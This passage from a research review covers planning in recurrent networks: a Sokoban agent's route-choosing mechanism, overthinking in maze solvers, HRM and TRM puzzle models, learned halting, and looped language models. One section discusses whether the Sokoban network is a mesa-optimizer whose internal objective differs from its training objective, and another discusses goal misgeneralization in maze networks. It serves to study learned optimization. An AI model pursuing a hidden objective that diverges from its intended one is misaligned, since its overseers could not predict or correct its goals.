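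Unlike a discounted value, activity in the path channels does not depend on the length of the route. (Activity fades on large boards because the plan breaks down before the route is complete.) Taufeeque and colleagues therefore suspected that the network selects whichever route it completes first. To test this, they started the network with two partly drawn routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which had more activity because it reached the target in a straight line. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter route.

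In ordinary play, a short route has fewer squares to fill in, so the rule usually gives the right answer. Value iteration would have corrected the misleading start after enough updates, but the network can't because the winning route suppresses the one that should have replaced it.

This also helps answer whether the agent evaluates its plans, the condition that earlier tests left most in doubt. The network removes routes that run into walls and favours routes that reach a target. When two routes both work, its choice depends on which connects first, how straight each one is, and fixed biases. The researchers liken path-channel activity to a value function because it spreads positive and negative signals along a route and determines which alternative is chosen. The comparison is fair for feasibility, but they found nothing in these channels that estimates how much reward a route will bring.

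### What the analysis leaves out

The explained part of the network handles one box at a time, and the hidden state has no unified representation of the whole arrangement. A fairly small hand-written network could also find routes for single boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the trained network does the harder part, choosing the order of the boxes and their targets. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps, and they don't know what makes it switch.

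The 21 unlabelled channels may help explain the procedure. The researchers describe them in one place as not very useful and in another as sometimes important, especially on harder levels. They also fitted a linear model to each channel's activity. For the unlabelled channels, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activity when it used only the visible objects, and 0.40 when it also used future moves. So these channels contain information about the plan, but nobody has worked out how they represent it.

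Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the two are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can make the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

The procedure may also be specific to this game and architecture. In slides on their probing study, Bush and colleagues report signs that a DRC plans only forwards in Mini PacMan, with a varying horizon. Researchers have mostly studied language models' activity on chosen examples. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the best-known explanations of planning in these models, from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an account of the weights applies to every input. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also uses interventions to locate planning in language models. There seems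 to be no comparable account of how a large model's weights implement planning.

### The claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A *mesa-optimizer* is an optimizer that another optimizer, such as gradient descent, has produced by training. This matters for safety because the objective that the trained system searches by, its *mesa-objective*, may differ from the one that people trained it on. Hubinger called the definition of an optimizer "very mechanistic" on the podcast AXRP (2021), because it depends on what happens inside a system and not on how good its results are.

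Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes it from an earlier candidate, transformers that fit a regression line to examples in their input but do not act in any environment. The group had already called the network a mesa-optimizer in a 2024 post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, but its evidence then was mainly that the agent played better with more time, which was not enough under Hubinger's definition. The weights are much better evidence, though nobody seems to have published a reply to the claim yet.

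The network meets the requirement of internal search reasonably well. It develops alternative routes, abandons some and keeps others, and the researchers can identify the kernels responsible. It never lists complete plans and scores them one by one, but the definition doesn't require that, and few efficient search methods would qualify if it did.

The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to meet. The same activity serves as both the plan and its score, so there is no separate place to read off the network's objective. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have identified only "sort of a value function", but they still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The best candidate for an objective is something like "connect each box to a target without crossing a wall", which the network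 represents through the kernels that start routes at targets and the negative activity at walls.

Under a loose definition, even a simple maze solver can count as a learned optimizer. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post about work from 2023 that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that solves loop-free mazes. It marks dead ends as negative and spreads these marks back to each junction until only the path between the two end points remains. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" but of little use for studying more capable ones, because it can pursue so few goals. A loop-free maze has only one path between its end points, so the network never has to choose between paths that work. The Sokoban network is a more interesting case because it makes that choice and acts on it.

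It also shows how a mesa-objective can differ from what an observer would infer. The glossary in MIRI's *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, the one that a perfect analysis of behaviour would recover. This agent's path channels contain no penalty for moves, and the experiment with two partly drawn routes made the network prefer a 13-square route to a 7-square one. An observer might still conclude that the agent had learned such a penalty, because training penalised it by 0.1 for every move and it usually takes short routes in ordinary play. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign, which seems right for Sokoban.

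The evidence therefore supports calling the network a mesa-optimizer for the routes of single boxes, if starting points and obstacles alone can count as an objective. However, the agent earns the reward of 10 for finishing the whole level. It would be a mesa-optimizer for that goal only if it also compared box orders by whether they lead to a solution, and the part of the network that decides the order is still unexplained.

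## When extra steps do not help, and how that shows

In Sokoban, planned routes fade on boards larger than those used in training, and the benefit of thinking steps can shrink as training continues. Other networks fail in different ways with more internal steps, and researchers who know the signs can usually tell the failures apart.

### Answers that get worse with more steps

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained convolutional networks on 50,000 small mazes. Each network received a picture of a maze and had to mark every square on the shortest path. One wrong square counted as a failure. The training pictures were 9 × 9 squares, showing a 5 × 5 grid of cells and the walls between them. In training, a block of four layers ran 20 times on each maze. On 13 × 13 mazes, the networks solved about half with 20 repetitions and over 70% with 25.

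Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the repetition at which the network was most confident, which partly hid the later drop in accuracy. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, ran such networks for longer and found that accuracy rises and then collapses. They call this *overthinking* and suggest two causes. The network received the maze only at the start, so errors in the update could gradually distort or erase its stored copy. Training also used the same number of repetitions every time, so the network could learn behaviour that works only at that number.

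Their remedy for the lost maze was to feed it in again at every repetition, as the DRC does with its observation. To stop the network from depending on the repetition count, they added a second loss. With a limit of m = 30 repetitions, each training step does the following:

- It runs the network for a random number n of repetitions, from 0 to m − 1, without tracking gradients.
- It runs k more repetitions with gradients, where k is random and n + k is at most m.
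- It penalises errors in the answer at that point.

The network therefore has to improve any partial solution it starts from, even a flawed one. The total loss is (1 − α) times the ordinary loss after m repetitions plus α times the new loss.

On 59 × 59 mazes, networks without the repeated input solved none. Networks with it solved 83%, and networks with both changes solved 97%, although the best α was only 0.01. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues show one 801 × 801 maze that a network solved in 20,000 repetitions.

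They also replaced the hidden state with zeros after 50 repetitions on a 13 × 13 maze, and the network solved the maze again. When they swapped in the hidden state from a different maze, the network went back to solving the maze in its input. Value iteration also recovers from a bad start, but the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied may not.

A test on slightly harder problems can miss a failure that appears on much harder ones. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues weighted errors at later repetitions more heavily in the loss. The resulting networks solved over 99% of the training mazes and 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes, but no 59 × 59 mazes.

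These results are several years old, and all come from training on correct paths. Later researchers also varied the number of repetitions during training, and they examined what the maze networks had learned.

### Larger mazes and different mazes

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested DT-Net, their name for the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net, which Anil and colleagues designed in 2022 to reach the same result from any starting state. PI-Net is an *implicit network*, meaning it repeats its update until the hidden state stops changing and reads the answer from that fixed point.

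Both networks had trained on 9 × 9 mazes without loops, in which the start was always a dead end. With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved every test maze of the same kind up to 99 × 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but did worse beyond 59 × 59, and increasing its repetitions from 1,000 to 3,000 made no difference.

Knutson and colleagues then kept the mazes at 9 × 9 but let the path start anywhere. DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's to 94%, and both did worse when the starting square had more open neighbours. More repetitions did not restore the accuracy, though the change seems trivial to a person. Adding loops to the mazes hurt both networks far more. DT-Net's answers had stopped changing after 30 repetitions, so its errors did not come from having too few.

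The wrong answers suggest that DT-Net solves mazes by *dead-end filling*, which repeatedly blocks any open square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. Every square in a loop has at least two open neighbours, so this procedure never removes loops, and DT-Net's answers kept them too. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, its output agreed with dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong.

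The match isn't complete, because dead-end filling would still work when the start has several neighbours. But dead-end filling explains how a network can solve mazes a hundred times larger than its training mazes without comparing two routes. No maze in its training set had two routes, so being able to compare them would not have lowered the training loss. Knutson and colleagues describe this as possible goal misgeneralization, in which a network learns a goal that matches the intended one only on the training data.

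The researchers tried to fix this by training new networks on mazes with loops. Removing just 1% of walls at random created enough loops to raise overall accuracy sharply. But the new networks generalized less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match the networks' answers to any known procedure.

Bansal and colleagues had concluded that their networks' hidden states settle on a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues tracked these states on 100 mazes of each size, from repetition 3,001 to 3,400. PI-Net always reached a fixed point, but DT-Net did so on only 15 of the 9 × 9 mazes and on none of the larger ones. It usually alternated between two states instead. Its answers were still right because the final layers turned both states into the same path.

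Convergence of the hidden state is a poor sign that the answer is correct. PI-Net converged on every maze but got some of them wrong. DT-Net solved all the loop-free mazes with dead-end starts, even though it rarely converged. If the rule were to stop when the hidden state stops changing, DT-Net would run forever on most mazes.

### Gains that come from somewhere else

A recurrent network can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the repetition its designers emphasise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network of 27 million weights (HRM) with two transformer modules. The low-level module updates its state at every step and the high-level module only once per cycle:

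z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated, then z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

The whole network then runs up to 16 times on the same puzzle. Each pass starts from the previous pass's hidden state and ends with an answer. Training applies a loss to every answer, which is called *deep supervision*. Gradients don't cross from one pass to the next, and within a pass they flow back through only the last update of each module. That shortcut is justified if the states have already reached a fixed point.

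Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this to the *Tiny Recursive Model* (TRM), a single two-layer network with one state for the current answer and another for intermediate work. Both models learn from solved puzzles, not from reward. The table shows accuracy in percent. Maze-Hard has 30 × 30 mazes whose shortest paths exceed 110 squares. In the two ARC-AGI sets, the model sees a few pairs of grids that share a transformation and has to apply it to a new grid.

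| Test | One-pass network | HRM | TRM with attention | TRM without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0.0 | 55.0 | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| Maze-Hard | 0.0 | 74.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

The nearly perfect Sudoku performance reported in the abstract of *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* is for a set called Sudoku-Extreme Full. The scores above instead come from training on about 1,000 Sudoku puzzles or mazes, plus many altered copies of the Sudokus and a few of each maze. The best design for Sudoku solved no mazes, so recursion did not give it a general ability to search.

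*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), an independent analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, traces most of HRM's performance to the outer loop. According to the figures that Jolicoeur-Martineau quotes, deep supervision raised ARC-AGI-1 accuracy from 19% to 39%, while replacing an ordinary single pass with the two-module recursion raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. This is evidence against the two-speed hierarchy as the explanation, but not against repetition, because the outer loop also reuses the same weights and carries the hidden state forward. Most of the outer loop's benefit came from using it during training.

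ARC Prize also found that HRM gained little from training on other tasks, and that most of its performance came from memorising solutions to the tasks used in the evaluation. HRM and TRM learn a separate label for each ARC puzzle from its example grids, and they take the most common answer from 1,000 altered versions of the puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced the label in a trained TRM with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from about 40% to zero. TRM's repeated steps on these puzzles therefore depend on information about each puzzle already stored in its weights.

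Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRMs on Sudoku with different amounts of recursion. Accuracy rose from 63.2% with 7 layers of computation per pass to 87.4% with 42, then fell to 84.2% with 72. When gradients went back through only the last updates, as in HRM, the 42-layer version reached 56.5%. Both versions ran the same steps, so most of the gain depended on sending gradients back through more of them. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion helps by reducing overfitting compared with a larger network, but says there is no theory to support this.

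HRM also shows the older failure. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes an easy Sudoku with only one row missing. HRM had the right answer after two passes, then changed it to a wrong one. On another puzzle, HRM failed to fill in a single missing cell. These cases violate the fixed-point assumption that HRM's training relies on. Jolicoeur-Martineau had already noted that the high-level state was still changing at every step in the original paper's example. Early stopping during training may add to the problem. HRM usually moves on to a new Sudoku after fewer than two passes, so it may get little training in keeping a correct answer, but at test time it runs all 16 passes.

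Wang and colleagues describe the high-level module as responsible for "slow, abstract planning", but Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded its state on a Sudoku puzzle and found that it was the current answer. A designer's name for a module isn't evidence that the module plans. The Sudoku scores aren't evidence of planning either, because a network could reach the same scores by repeatedly correcting cells that conflict.

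### The same number of steps for every decision

A network that runs a fixed number of steps, N, uses as much computation on an easy move as on a hard one. Signs of this problem are that the best N differs between tasks, or that most decisions would be the same with fewer steps. The usual remedy is *learned halting*, in which the network also learns when to stop.

In Adaptive Computation Time, which Graves proposed in 2016, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step and stops when these numbers add up to almost 1. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) gives the equations, including a "ponder cost" that penalises extra steps. *PonderNet* (2021) treats each number as the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not already stopped. If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the network stops after one, two or three steps with probabilities 0.2,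 0.4 and 0.4, or after 2.2 steps on average. Training minimises the average loss over all possible stopping points.

Those methods need a loss for the answer at each step. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns only the return that followed the action it took. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, deal with this by treating the number of steps d and the action a as one joint choice:

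p(a, d | s) = q(d | s) π_d(a | s),

where q is the probability of stopping after d steps and π_d is the policy at that depth. If the return is better than expected, the policy gradient makes both the action and the stopping time more likely. A separate term penalises the expected number of steps. The network also learns to predict the return after every step, but these predictions don't control when it stops.

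In principle, a rule that chooses the number of steps for each state can beat any fixed schedule. Suppose one state in five needs five steps and the rest need one. An ideal rule uses 1.8 steps on average and loses no reward. Salla and Stepputtis prove that a schedule with the same average that ignores the state must lose some reward if stopping early reduces reward in the hard states. The theorem assumes that the rule already recognises the hard states, which it has to learn in training.

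The experiments covered twelve tasks, including simulated robots, grid worlds and one language task, and allowed at most eight steps. The agents used 3.3 steps on average. Compared with agents that used the best fixed number of steps for each task, they earned a higher mean reward on seven tasks, an equal one on one task and a lower one on four. Only three of the seven gains were statistically significant. On a task where a robot picks up a cube, the agent scored 0.4926, against 0.4911 for an agent that always took four steps.

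In an ablation on the same task, adding learned stopping raised reward from 0.421 to 0.472. But agents without it took one step per decision and agents with it took about 3.6, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better timing from that of more computation. The agent with four fixed steps and no learned stopping scored above 0.472, although it came from a separate training run with its own tuning.

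Salla and Stepputtis also cut decisions short in trained agents. On the nine tasks where learned halting had beaten an agent trained under the same eight-step limit, stopping the longest decisions after one step lowered reward by 0.089 on average. Stopping an equal number of randomly chosen decisions lowered it by 0.043. But stopping the longest decisions early removes more steps, and when the researchers removed the same total number of steps from each group, the difference shrank to 0.012. The agents therefore seem to rely slightly more on computation in the decisions where they use more of it, but most of the original difference came from the number of steps removed.

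Learned halting failed most clearly in FourRooms, a grid world where the agent has to find its way through connected rooms. It scored 0.951, while always using eight steps scored 0.973. It also did worse than a fixed-depth agent matched to its average number of steps at all twenty loss-weight settings tested. On a task with rare events, a single step did best. Reward can thus train a useful stopping rule, but there is little evidence yet that choosing when to stop improves behaviour more than a well-chosen fixed number of steps does. The speed benefit is more secure, since decisions with learned halting took 31% to 44% less time than with eight fixed steps on the four control tasks measured.

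### Looped language models

Most of the networks discussed so far work on grids. The main attempt to use repeated internal steps on ordinary text is the looped language model. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced one, Huginn-0125, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). *LoopCD* (2026) describes Huginn-0125 as two layers that run once, a group of four layers that runs 32 times, and two more layers that run once. The model therefore has eight layers of weights but performs 132 layers of computation for each token.

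Other groups, including Zhu and colleagues, have since trained more models of this kind, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists methods for converting an existing language model into a looped one. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) continues training an ordinary model with a random number of loops at each step, with averages of 4, 8 or 32. This follows the training method of Geiping and colleagues and, much like the random repetitions in the maze networks, requires the shared layers to work at many depths. *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that looped models tend to need substantially more computation to train than comparable ordinary ones, and can run out of memory when they loop many times.

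It is harder to establish what the loops compute. A model choosing between "a" and "an" could use its loops to work out which word fits the text so far. Or it could consider several nouns that might come next, judge which makes the best sentence, and choose the article to match. Either computation could raise a benchmark score as the number of loops grows, but only the second would be planning in the sense used for Sokoban agents.

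The next-token training objective doesn't show whether a looped model uses its loops to plan ahead. It doesn't directly reward a hidden state for representing later tokens, but people plan what they write, so a model that anticipates later words may predict the next one better. *LoopMTP* (2026) describes looping as refining the representation of each token, and cites the concern that next-token training may limit a model's ability to plan ahead. To address this, it also trains the looped model to predict several future tokens in its hidden state. If such a model scores higher, the added training signal has helped, but the score is little evidence of what a looped model does with its loops without that signal.

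*Solve the Loop* likewise gives as a reason for looping that it lets a model refine a prediction before committing to it. Whether refinement is all that looped models do is an empirical question. It appears to be still open in 2026, because better scores with more loops can't answer it and the tests that could are difficult outside a fixed task. This difficulty arises even with grids. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) uses activation patching and ablation to study HRM on Sudoku and mazes, but not on ARC-AGI, where the tasks differ too much for the results to be easily interpreted. Text varies at least as much, and it has no board squares on which to look for a plan.
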